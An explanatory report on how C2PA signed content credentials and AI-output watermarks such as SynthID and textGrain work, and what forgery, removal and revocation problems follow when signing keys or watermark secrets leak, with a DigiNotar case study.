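# What happens to content provenance schemes when signing keys or watermark secrets leak

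## The secrets behind signed credentials and watermarks

Content provenance is the history of who or what produced a photo, video, sound recording or text, and what anyone did to it afterwards. Two technologies now carry most of that information. Content Credentials are signed records that a camera, an editing program or an AI service attaches to a file. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The watermarks discussed here are patterns that AI companies hide in the words, pixels or sound their models produce. People do not notice them, but a matching detector can find them.

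Signed credentials and watermarks both spread quickly in 2026, partly because of EU law. Since 2 August, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, images, audio and video should carry at least two layers of marking, and free-form text longer than 200 tokens should carry a watermark (a token is a word or a piece of one).

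Content Credentials depend on a secret signing key, a number used to make signatures. A watermark depends on a secret watermark key, which determines the pattern and which the detector needs to find that pattern. A mark is good evidence of origin only as long as nobody else can use the secret behind it. If someone else can, the damage depends on how the mark works.

### Making and checking a Content Credential

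When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software builds a manifest, the signed record of how the file came about. C2PA (2025) describes three components of a manifest: assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file. The standard lists 20 types, and every manifest must include two of them, a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding" that ties the record to that file alone. The binding is normally a hash, a short string that a public formula computes from the file's bytes, so changing the picture changes the hash. The claim gathers the assertions into a single structure, which the camera signs with its signing key.

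Digital signatures use a pair of numbers called keys. The owner keeps the signing key private and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that a signature over an exact sequence of bytes came from the signing key, but they can't use it to make a signature.

A public key alone doesn't identify its holder, so the manifest also contains a certificate in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches for the holder's identity. The CA signs the certificate with its own key. C2PA uses the X.509 certificate format, which secure websites also use, but keeps a separate trust list of the CAs whose certificates a verifier should accept. Version 2.0 of the specification introduced this list in January 2024, and CAs now join it through a conformance programme. The certificate also records a security level, which is the CA's assessment of how well the signing product protects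 its key and data.

The verifier, which may be a website or a button in a photo viewer, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, checks the signature with the public key, and checks whether the certificate leads back to a CA on the trust list. C2PA's threat model distinguishes three grades of result. A file is "well-formed" if software can parse it without errors, and "valid" if the signature also matches and the certificate has not expired or been revoked, meaning that verifiers have been told to stop trusting it. It is "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to a listed CA. The last grade matters because anybody can create their own certificate and use it to produce a valid signature.

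Photographs outlast the certificates used to sign them, so the standard adds a trusted time-stamp, which is a signed statement from a separate service that this file and this manifest existed at a given moment. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a time-stamp lets verifiers go on checking a signature indefinitely, because they can check whether the certificate was valid when the camera signed. A camera without a network connection cannot fetch a time-stamp on the spot, but its owner can add one later if the certificate is still in date. Without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. After a key is stolen, time-stamps can also separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it, and the revocation rules rely on this distinction.

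C2PA states that Content Credentials do not establish whether the provenance data is true. A passed check shows only that someone in control of the signing key signed these exact bytes. Concluding that the signer was the person or device named on the certificate requires assuming that the owner kept the key secure. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers start without the signing keys, though they may try to get them, and it leaves the enforcement of key secrecy outside the specification. The conformance programme sets security requirements for keys separately. This division is sensible for a file format, but the format alone offers little help in judging a file once a key has leaked.

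### Hiding a signal in word choice

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every candidate a probability and then drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" but is very unlikely to be "sugary". A watermark changes the source of this randomness. Anthropic compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves could work out afterwards that the moves came from pi.

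Scott Aaronson devised the watermarking scheme that most later ones descend from, now called Gumbel-max, while working at OpenAI in 2022. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A pseudorandom function takes the watermark key, the few preceding tokens and a candidate for the next token, and returns a score r between 0 and 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same score. The program picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gives that candidate.

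The exponent prevents a high score from selecting a very improbable word. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of just under 0.6 and a score of 0.5, "grey" has 0.4 and 0.9, and "sugary" has 0.001 and 0.99. Applying the exponent gives about 0.31, 0.77 and 0.00004, so the program writes "grey". A high score can decide between two reasonable words, but here even 0.99 isn't enough to select an absurd one. Averaged over all possible keys, the program chooses each word at a rate exactly equal to its probability, so this kind of watermark need not make the writing worse.

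Aaronson explains in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that the detector needs only the sequence of tokens and the key, not the prompt or the model's probabilities. For every token, it recomputes the score r and adds −log(1 − r) to a total, using natural logarithms. Tokens chosen because of a high score contribute a lot. For example, three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 contribute about 2.3, 1.6 and 3.0, for a total of about 6.9. In unmarked text, the scores are unrelated to the words, so each token contributes 1 on average and the total for three tokens averages 3.

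A total of 6.9 against an average of 3 is weak evidence of a watermark. Totals for unmarked text follow a gamma distribution, so about 3% of unmarked three-token texts would reach 6.9 by chance. Longer texts give stronger evidence. Thirty tokens scoring at the same rate would total 69, where unmarked text averages 30, and chance would produce a total that high less than once in a million tries. The operator's choice of threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked.

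Real text often gives a watermark less room than the toy example does. Where only one continuation makes sense, as in Anthropic's example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the model chooses its most likely token whatever that token's score, so the position adds no signal. Code, light proofreading and short passages therefore carry weak watermarks. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives a detection rate of about 80% on 200-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, for textGrain, the text watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026.

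That figure of 3 is an average over keys. A company uses one key for everything, and even if that key never leaks, it may happen to favour common phrases and so wrongly flag too much ordinary text. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, drew 1,000 random keys for each of several schemes and set the detectors to a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. With a version of Gumbel-max that looks back one token, roughly one key in ten wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of ordinary web text. Looking back four tokens eliminated these bad keys on web text, but some remained on computer code.

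The text watermarks in commercial use differ in how they use the key to influence word choice. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, selects each token through a tournament among candidates, with rounds that depend on scores computed from the key. TextGrain uses key-dependent scores to bias the model's choice, and limits the bias according to how much real choice the model has. In both cases, the detector recomputes the scores with the key.

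Image watermarks put the signal into the picture itself because there is no sequence of choices to steer. In Google DeepMind's image version of SynthID, according to PPC Land, a trained neural network called an encoder adds a faint disturbance to the finished image. A matching decoder returns a score for whether a mark is present, along with a hidden message that can distinguish one customer from another. The message is 136 bits long in the version for outside partners. Dao and colleagues describe two designs that intervene earlier. Tree-Ring writes a key pattern into the random noise that an image generator starts from, and Stable Signature retrains part of the generator so that every picture contains a fixed string of bits. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the key as the one thing an operator must hide, while the algorithm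 may be public. That division is less clear for a learned scheme like SynthID, because much of what an attacker would want is in the trained networks, whose weights Google has not released.

### Who has to hold the secret

A newspaper needs only public keys and a trust list to check Content Credentials, so adding more verifiers doesn't increase the risk of leaking a signing key. In a statistical text watermark, by contrast, the sampler (the part of the program that picks tokens) and the detector share one fixed secret key, as Milis and colleagues describe it, so anyone who receives a complete detector can also make the mark. *Text Watermarking* (2026), an essay by the software developer Tim Bray, reduces the provider's whole security problem to keeping one number secret, the seed of its random-number generator.

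This largely explains why companies run watermark detectors on their own servers and limit access to them, so users have to trust the results. Learned image watermarks are a partial exception because the encoder and decoder are separate networks, and a stolen decoder could not by itself add the mark to an image. But its holder could test unlimited changes to an image until the detection score moved in the direction they wanted.

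Researchers have also built watermarks with public keys. These schemes embed a digital signature in a model's word choices, so that anyone can check the watermark but only the provider can make it. Milis and colleagues find them impractical so far. Some work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and others become intractable where the model has little freedom in its wording. No published design is robust, fast and publicly checkable at the same time.

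A manifest contains a certificate that a certificate authority can revoke, and it often includes a date. A typical text watermark has neither, so its owner has much less to announce after a leak.

### Five ways a secret fails

A key "leak" can mean any of five events, which differ in whether they allow forgery (putting a valid mark on content that did not come from the claimed source), removal (altering marked content until the detector no longer finds the mark), or both.

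**A key is copied** when someone obtains the number itself from a server, a device or insecure software. A thief with a copied signing key can forge credentials by signing anything in the owner's name, and inspecting the signature won't reveal the forgery because the signature is valid. The stolen key doesn't help with removing credentials, which never required a key. C2PA doesn't prevent someone from deleting the whole manifest, and a screenshot has the same effect. A copied watermark key allows both forgery and removal, because its holder can compute the score of every word and raise or lower the total.

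An attacker can guess a key if the owner drew it from too few possibilities or from a predictable source of randomness. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for one computer to try them all, while a properly made key has more than all the world's computers could try. As with a copied key, the attacker can then forge signatures, or forge and remove watermarks. But the owner may have no break-in to discover, because the attacker can test guesses against a public key or watermarked text without touching the owner's systems.

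**Misuse without extraction.** An attacker can get a device to sign something false while the key stays in the hardware. C2PA's threat model gives the example of an attacker who inserts data between a camera's lens and its processor, so that the camera signs a scene that was never in front of it. A stolen login to a signing service has the same effect. The result is forgery, even though the key's protection worked as designed.

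A watermark can mislead readers even when its secret has not leaked. Anyone with an account can ask Claude to translate an essay, and Anthropic confirms that the translation carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word. The watermark is then accurate about the wording but misleading about whose ideas the text expresses. Piggybacking, as Milis and colleagues call it, is closer to true forgery. Someone changes a few words of a marked text, enough to reverse its meaning or insert a name, while most of the watermark's pattern survives.

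An attacker may be able to learn a watermark's pattern from marked outputs or from a detector. In practice, signed credentials don't have this problem, because cryptographers design signature schemes so that even a huge number of genuine signatures doesn't help anyone make a new one. A watermark has to leave a regularity in the output for a detector to find, and a large enough sample may reveal it. A detector may return a yes or no, a probability, or a score for each token, and the more detail it returns, the more an attacker can learn. Attackers can use what they learn to forge or remove watermarks, though success rates vary widely with the scheme and the access they have.

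Dao and colleagues note that a text watermark survives paraphrasing best when its scores depend on only a few preceding tokens, but that a longer context makes the pattern harder to steal. Image watermarks are also vulnerable. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 an independent developer, Alosh Denny, analysed roughly 123,000 images from Google's Gemini and identified fixed frequencies that carry the SynthID mark. Denny reported weakening the mark without visibly damaging the images, and the same frequencies could in principle be used to forge it. These results rest on Denny's own measurements.

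**A weakness in the algorithm** undermines every key that relies on it, however carefully its owner guarded it. A method for computing signing keys from public keys, or a practical way of making two different files with the same hash, would allow forgery in the name of every signer using that algorithm. Switching to a new key of the same type would not help. C2PA can change its list of permitted algorithms, but its threat model excludes attacks by quantum computers. A flaw in a watermark's pseudorandom function could allow forgery, removal or both.

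Rewriting a text strips its watermark, with no mathematical discovery needed. Aaronson points to a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can withstand every attempt at removal. Rijo reports that textGrain's detection rate falls to 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words. A leaked key therefore makes text watermarks only a little easier to remove, and the main new danger is forgery. For images, a leaked secret that shows people how to remove the watermark may do more damage, because the mark can survive heavy editing. DeepMind tested the partner version of SynthID against 30 kinds of alteration, such as cropping and compression. According to PPC Land's summary, the detector still found 99.72% of marked images across the worst-case alterations taken together, and 98.06% in the hardest category, which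 combined alterations at maximum strength.

### What a forgery makes people believe

A forged camera credential makes a fake look real, so a fabricated photograph with a news agency's signature can mislead anyone who trusts the agency. Forging an AI watermark makes human work look machine-made, which can discredit a genuine photograph or get a student accused of cheating. Milis and colleagues also describe a forger who targets the AI company itself by putting its watermark in a defamatory sentence so that the company is blamed.

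The effect of a forged mark depends more on what the mark states than on the technology behind it. AI companies also attach Content Credentials that declare a picture to be synthetic, and a thief with one of those signing keys could cast doubt on real pictures just as a watermark forger could. Removing marks instead hides a synthetic image's origin, because the image then looks like any of the billions of files that never had marks, and a verifier can conclude nothing from their absence.

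### Who uses what in late 2026

Camera manufacturers and some phone makers sign pictures with Content Credentials when they are taken, and photo-editing programs add records of later changes. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, is dated 5 January. According to C2PA, its additions include live video and plain text documents.

Google applies SynthID to images, video, audio and text from its own models. By May 2026, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land. OpenAI adds both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface (API). It says it uses both because uploads, resizing and screenshots can strip metadata. OpenAI also adds a SynthID watermark to its audio.

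OpenAI watermarks text with its own textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that API customers anywhere can opt in, while the watermark in ChatGPT and Codex is for eligible users in the European Union. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased approach in which researchers get access to the detector first.

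Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported image files and watermarks the text of new Claude models. It calls its text watermark a version of SynthID-Text, although PPC Land has described Anthropic's approach as a different route from SynthID. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic runs the published algorithm with its own key, so a leak of Google's text key would not expose Claude's. Google's current and future image models, by contrast, can all share one SynthID encoder, and a thief who copied it could apply the watermark used for all of them.

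## What signing systems plan to do when a key is compromised

Someone who steals a signing key can make signatures as valid as the owner's. To recover from the theft, verifiers need information from outside the signature, namely the date from which they should stop trusting the key and some evidence of when each signature was made.

C2PA's rules for supplying that information are in its technical specification. The rules described here are from version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) published in January. Version 2.4 followed in April. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) say that version 2.4 addresses none of the weaknesses they found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, their security analysis of C2PA. The eleven researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also tested verification tools, which often behaved differently from what the design suggests.

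### Revoking a certificate

When an owner reports a stolen key, the CA that issued the certificate can revoke it. C2PA shares revocation status through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A program asks a server run by the CA about a certificate, and the server returns a signed answer saying that the certificate is good or has been revoked since a given time. The main alternative is a certificate revocation list, a file naming every certificate that a CA has revoked. C2PA forbids signing products to use these lists, because downloading one for each CA takes time and a list could be too large to attach to a photo. Golaszewski and colleagues think this is a mistake, partly because lists are better for privacy. An OCSP query reveals which certificate someone is interested in, while downloading a whole list does not.

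Under C2PA, a camera or editing program should also query the OCSP server about its certificate before signing and store the signed response in the manifest. If it does, it must obtain a trusted time-stamp after signing. The file then carries evidence that the CA considered the certificate good shortly before the signing, and that the signature existed by a certain time. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, verifiers then don't need to go online when somebody views the file.

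This is why a manifest can stay valid after its certificate expires, or even after the CA revokes it. The certificate only needs to have been valid when the camera signed.

Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

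C2PA makes looking up a certificate's current status optional. If a verifier does look it up and finds a revocation that covers the date of the signature, the manifest cannot count as valid. But C2PA classes a skipped OCSP check or an unreachable server as informational, not as a failure, so a verifier can report a manifest as valid without having checked for revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues say C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, and argue that this defeats every security goal they examined, because an attacker can keep using a key that everyone knows is stolen.

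One test of whether verification tools report revoked certificates used an AI image that a Nikon camera had signed, under a certificate that Nikon revoked in November 2025. Two tools that had passed C2PA's conformance programme checked the image. Adobe's Inspect reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither mentioned the revocation. The test shows that conforming tools can miss a revocation, though one image and two tools are too few to show how common the problem is.

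### A theft in March, discovered in June

Suppose someone copies a news agency's signing key on 1 March. The agency keeps using the key until it discovers the theft on 1 June, and has the CA revoke the certificate that day. The CA must also decide what date to put on the revocation, which could be the day of discovery or, if investigators can establish it, the day of the theft.

Revocation can apply to some of a certificate's signatures and not to others, depending on their time-stamps, as C2PA explains in its security guidance. For a verifier that looks up the certificate's status after 1 June, that principle gives these results:

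| File | Revocation dated 1 March | Revocation dated 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, time-stamped in February | Survives | Survives |
| Genuine, time-stamped in April | Fails | Survives |
| Forged, time-stamped in April | Fails | Survives |
| Forged, time-stamped in July | Fails | Fails |
| Genuine, no trusted time-stamp | Fails | Fails |
| Forged, no trusted time-stamp | Fails | Fails |

Dating the revocation to March invalidates every forgery, but also three months of the agency's own work. Dating it to June leaves both the work and the forgeries from those months valid. No date can separate the genuine April files from the forged ones, because both have the same certificate and equally good time-stamps. A real CA would also rarely know the day of the theft. If the agency can show only that the key was safe on 1 January, the cautious choice is to backdate the revocation to January, which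 invalidates two more months of genuine pictures.

A verifier should judge a file without a trusted time-stamp by the current date, according to a comment in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.1*, a C2PA code library. So on 31 May all of these files pass, including forgeries, and from 1 June they all fail, even a photograph from the year before the theft. A camera can write its own signing time into the manifest, but C2PA sensibly ignores that time in its certificate checks, since a thief could write any date there.

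Trusted time-stamps are harder to fake because a separate service supplies the date. If the thief makes a picture in April and presents it as a February photograph, it still gets an April time-stamp. In C2PA's current format, the service stamps the finished signature. In an older format, now deprecated, it stamped only the claim, which didn't prove that anybody had signed the claim by that date.

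All of this depends on the time-stamping services keeping their own keys secret. Someone who stole one of those keys could backdate forgeries to February, and they would still validate under either revocation date. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers do not start with time-stamping keys or signing keys.

Backdating the revocation to March also works only if the verifier checks the certificate's status again. The forged April file can contain an authentic OCSP response from April that lists the certificate as good, because the CA had no reason yet to suspect a theft. Storing this response makes offline checking possible years later, but a verifier that relies on it alone will miss the March revocation date. The design therefore suits expired certificates and thefts that somebody notices at once, but it gives much less protection when a theft goes unnoticed for three months.

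Golaszewski and colleagues also found that nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so somebody can replace the time-stamp without breaking the signature. They did this to an image, and verification tools displayed the new date without a warning.

Swapping time-stamps seems to endanger mainly the news agency's genuine files. C2PA requires a time-stamp to match the signature it accompanies, and an honest time-stamping service stamps only the current date. Swapping could therefore make a February photograph look as though the agency had signed it in July, after the revocation, but it should not be able to make an April forgery look like a February photograph. This fits the abstract of the full study, in which Golaszewski and colleagues write that altered time-stamps "cast doubt on provenance". They suggest putting evidence of the time inside the signed data instead.

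Forgeries can also end up inside other people's files. Suppose a magazine uses the forged April picture in a collage in May. Its editing program must validate the picture and record the result, which in May is a pass, and then signs the collage with the magazine's own uncompromised key. C2PA requires verifiers to return results for the older manifests inside a file as well as the newest one, so a later check could still expose the revoked certificate, but again only if the verifier looks up the certificate's current status.

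If the agency has kept its spring originals, it can sign them again with a new key. The new time-stamps would prove only that the pictures existed in June, which is little help if the dispute is about whether they existed in April.

### Withdrawing trust from a certificate authority

If the stolen key belongs to the certificate authority (CA) itself, the thief can keep issuing new certificates, so revoking them one at a time won't work. C2PA can instead limit trust in the CA through its trust list, where each CA's entry can have a start date and an end date.

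Under the specification, a verifier must not use a CA's entry for a signature time-stamped after the CA's end date. If the signature has no time-stamp, the verifier must use the current date instead. Setting a CA's end date to 1 March would thus give the same results as a March revocation, but for all of that CA's customers at once. Deleting the entry would be harsher, because even photographs time-stamped years earlier would lose their link to a listed CA.

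The specification provides no such dates for time-stamping services. Verifiers keep a plain list of the authorities behind these services, so removing a compromised authority would seem to invalidate its genuine time-stamps along with the false ones.

It's also unclear what a viewer would see after C2PA dropped a CA. The specification defines "trusted" as a grade above "valid", which suggests that a file could stop being trusted but remain valid. But its step-by-step procedure requires the verifier to reject a claim if the certificate does not lead back to a listed CA. Two careful programmers could read those passages differently. Golaszewski and colleagues found conforming tools that gave contradictory verdicts on the same file, although they attribute this to other causes, including missing version numbers and overly liberal policies.

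Users may also have their own trust lists, which C2PA does not control. Verification software should let users add their own CAs, and it may offer a private address book of individual certificates they have chosen to trust. The software may delete an address book entry only when the user asks, so removing a CA from the official list would leave those entries in place.

Until C2PA set up its official trust list, verifiers relied on an interim list, which closed to changes on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it still count, to support older products. Verifiers may use it alongside the official list if they distinguish files that depend on one list from files that depend on the other. The Verify tool still used the interim list after the freeze. The Content Authenticity Initiative states that the interim list will receive no updates, and that content signed while its certificate was in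 date will always be valid under the older rules. Taken literally, this means that nobody can remove a certificate from the interim list if its key leaks now. The only remedy left would be for the CA to revoke the certificate, and many verifiers may not check for revocation.

If an algorithm is broken, C2PA would have to change a different list, its list of permitted algorithms. It can deprecate the algorithm, so that products stop signing with it but verifiers still accept signatures that use it, or remove it, so that verifiers reject all those signatures. Neither option depends on when a file was signed, so verifiers would either accept new forgeries along with old photographs or reject both. In version 2.3, the deprecated list is empty, and all the permitted signature algorithms are RSA or elliptic-curve types.

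### Assurance levels

C2PA signing certificates record a security level, called an assurance level, which the conformance programme has defined and enforced since version 2.3, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). A device that signs offline in a less secure environment can get a certificate whose assurance level reflects that environment. The report recommends that verification tools still show records from such devices, but in a way that discourages people from relying on them too heavily.

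*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) reports that the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones reached Assurance Level 2, the highest that existed in September 2025. Before Google's CA issues a certificate, the phone must supply hardware-rooted evidence that it is a genuine device, that it started up securely, and that the request comes from the real camera app. The evidence also shows how recently the phone received security updates and that it created the signing key inside a tamper-resistant chip.

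Golaszewski and colleagues are much more critical of the conformance programme. They say it certifies products largely on companies' own reports, without examining how the products work or reading their source code, and sets no security requirements for verification tools. Google's description and this criticism can both be correct, because a phone may supply strong evidence every time it requests a certificate even if no outsider has ever inspected the camera app that uses the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of the programme, so some of their objections may be out of date.

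After a leak, the level can help someone judge how likely it is that a thief copied a particular key. It helps less when an attacker misuses a key without extracting it, because a well-protected chip will still sign false data if the phone's software sends it.

### Pixel 10: a new certificate for every photo

Most signing products use one key for many files, but a Pixel 10 uses each key and certificate for only one photo. Lynch and Hanna present this as a privacy measure. If a phone signed all its photos with the same key, anyone could compare the public keys and link a photo the owner posted anonymously to one posted under their real name.

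Giving each Pixel photo its own certificate also limits the damage from a copied key. Revoking the certificate invalidates the credentials of only one genuine photo, so the CA does not face a difficult choice of revocation date. A second photo signed under the same certificate would also be a warning sign.

The risk moves to the issuing of certificates. An attacker who could pass off a rogue program as the genuine camera app would not need to steal keys, because Google's CA would keep certifying new ones. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any credential depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches. Since the CA can see how recently a phone installed them, Google could presumably refuse certificates to phones with a known flaw. That would stop new forgeries but would not affect those already in circulation.

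Google's privacy protections would make it difficult to clean up after a compromise. Its CA does not log information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user, and Lynch and Hanna write that not even Google can link one person's photos to each other. If a phone turned out to have signed fakes, Google apparently could not identify that phone's other certificates. It could revoke the fakes' certificates one at a time as people found them, or revoke a much larger group that included certificates for other people's genuine photos.

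Checking whether a certificate has been revoked can also reveal what people are viewing. When every photo has its own certificate, an OCSP query reveals to the CA that somebody is looking at that photo. Online checks therefore reveal the most for a phone that uses a separate certificate for each photo, but the phone still needs them because revocation has no effect in practice if nobody looks up the certificate.

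The Pixel 10 can also make trusted time-stamps offline. It keeps a clock in a secure part of its main processor, separate from the clock that the user can change, and synchronises it when the phone is online. Between connections, the clock keeps running for as long as the phone has power. This helps a photographer in a remote place, but it means that the same device signs the photo and certifies its date. The signing keys are in a separate security chip, so a thief who copied a key would not automatically control the clock. Someone who controlled both the keys and the clock could put any date on a forgery.

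Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location recorded in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and another conforming tool, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without detecting the change. They didn't need a stolen key because the phone's signature doesn't cover the location. C2PA allows such exclusions so that people can remove private details later. The researchers also report that the Pixel 10 Pro incorporates some of their suggestions.

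### Apple Reference Image: one signature for every photographer

Apple introduced its own signing system in September 2026, for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) argues that other systems sign too late. A modern phone processes a picture heavily, and if it signs only after that processing, an attacker can first insert false pixels on the way from the sensor or alter the picture through a compromised operating system.

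Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor in Apple's design creates its own signing key on the production line and never releases it. The photographer has to choose a special mode, in which the camera restarts and the sensor signs the raw pixels before any other part of the phone can handle them. A separate security chip signs details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

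The negative also contains two dates. The phone obtains a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one, then requests another after taking the picture. The picture must have been taken between those two dates. If the photographer was offline for two days, the window would be at least two days wide.

A C2PA time-stamp supplies only the later limit, which shows whether a signature is older than a theft. The earlier limit is useful for stopping an old picture from passing as a new one, but it adds little to recovery from a leak. Apple also signs both dates together with the sensor data, so swapping one date for another, as Golaszewski and colleagues did with C2PA files, should invalidate the signature.

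A raw negative isn't viewable, so if the photographer wants to publish it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for processing private data. The servers check the sensor's signature and use a factory record to confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They then do the minimum processing needed to produce a picture. An AI model also scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics Apple expects of its sensors. If everything passes, Apple's signing service signs the picture, with the same signature for every photographer.

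Apple concedes that "no security system is perfect". The company says it can revoke a single photo or every photo from a particular sensor, in a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Gregory adds that Apple also keeps a running score for each sensor as part of its fraud analysis, and that a long enough drift from the expected characteristics can lead Apple to revoke all of that sensor's images.

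If a thief copied one sensor's key on 1 March, Apple would have some advantages over the news agency's CA. The forgeries would have to pass through Apple's servers to be signed, so Apple would have a chance to spot them. It could revoke every photo from the sensor, including genuine ones from February, or only selected photos. It might also be able to revoke photos by date, since each has a bounded capture time, but Apple only describes revocation by photo or by sensor.

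Risk is most concentrated in the signing service. A thief with its key could sign any picture without using a sensor or passing the checks on Apple's servers. Revoking sensors wouldn't help, because the fakes wouldn't come from one. Apple would presumably have to find each fake or withdraw trust from a signature that all Reference Images share. Gregory reports that Apple built the signature to stay secure for decades, but that protects more against advances in code-breaking than against theft.

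Gregory still considers the ability to respond to failure one of the design's main strengths. He also calls its capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality, and he approves of how it separates trusting a picture from identifying who took it. He has long experience building capture tools with the organisation WITNESS and has worked on C2PA's guiding principles. Apple briefed him before the launch.

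InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) collected reactions from developers who were more doubtful. One objection was that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on its cloud. Apple wants to prevent outside observers from telling whether two Reference Images came from the same device, but it needs some way to connect photos to a sensor if it is to revoke every photo that sensor took. Google made the opposite trade-off on the Pixel 10, where photos are harder to link and the damage from a compromised phone is harder to undo.

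Outside researchers have found at least one flaw in the servers Apple relies on. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) describes a vulnerability in Private Cloud Compute that earned its finder $150,000. The work predates Reference Image, so it is evidence only that the servers can have serious faults.

Developers also objected that someone could photograph a screen showing a fake image. The sensor would validly sign what it captured, and the servers would have a genuine negative to develop. Apple could revoke the picture once somebody reported it, but there would be no stolen key to look for. Specialist capture apps have checked for photographed screens for some time. According to Gregory, Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis does the same.

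## Breaches of certificate authorities and signing keys, 2011 to 2026

C2PA took its certificate format and revocation protocol from secure websites, where CAs have a longer record of failure. When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks that the site's certificate leads back to a CA in its trust store, the web's equivalent of a trust list. Someone with a false certificate for google.com who can also intercept a user's traffic can pose as Google and read whatever the user types.

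The best-documented failures involved websites, email and software downloads rather than photographs. They still provide dated evidence of how long a misused key can go unnoticed, who tends to notice it, and how much a repair disrupts honest users of the same key.

### DigiNotar (2011)

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that certified websites, supplied certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, and served the Dutch government. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), Fox-IT's report on the official investigation, an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment containing the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

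The intruder gained control of all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's CAs. The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key, so the intruder misused the keys without extracting them. The module would sign any certificate, false or genuine, while the right key was switched on. Staff switched keys on with smartcards, and DigiNotar had almost no records of when they had done so. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

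DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, nine days after the first false certificate, when an automated test its staff had just repaired showed that the certificates issued didn't match the company's records. The company revoked the false certificates it knew about, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the incident.

DigiNotar had missed at least one false certificate, which was valid for every Google subdomain. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Chrome makes additional checks on Google's own certificates and had blocked the page. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after its staff had first found false certificates.

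By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to impersonate Google. Many of the victims' browsers had sent DigiNotar OCSP queries to check its status, and Fox-IT used the records of those queries to count 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is much less certain, because several users can share an address and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 sent no queries.

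Those queries did little to protect the people whose browsers sent them, because DigiNotar had not yet revoked the certificate. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, the company changed its OCSP server to accept only certificates on a list of known valid ones. This in effect revoked all unknown certificates, including any false ones that nobody had found. C2PA relies on the same protocol, so a CA on its trust list would face the same choice between listing the bad certificates and listing the good ones. Listing the good ones is safer after a break-in, but a false certificate would still be accepted if it had the same serial number as a genuine one. Fox-IT thought DigiNotar's software might have been able to produce such certificates.

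DigiNotar could not recover because nobody could establish how far the damage went. It stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries was not evidence that a CA was safe. Fox-IT concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

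Legitimate customers needed longer to replace their certificates. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates not until 1 November. The tax administration kept using some after that, with extra security measures, because it considered the remaining risk minimal.

If C2PA's trust list had set an end date of 17 June, signatures time-stamped before the break-in could have remained valid, provided that the intruder could not also obtain backdated time-stamps. That risk is a good reason to run a CA and a time-stamping service on separate servers.

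### Microsoft's consumer signing key (2023)

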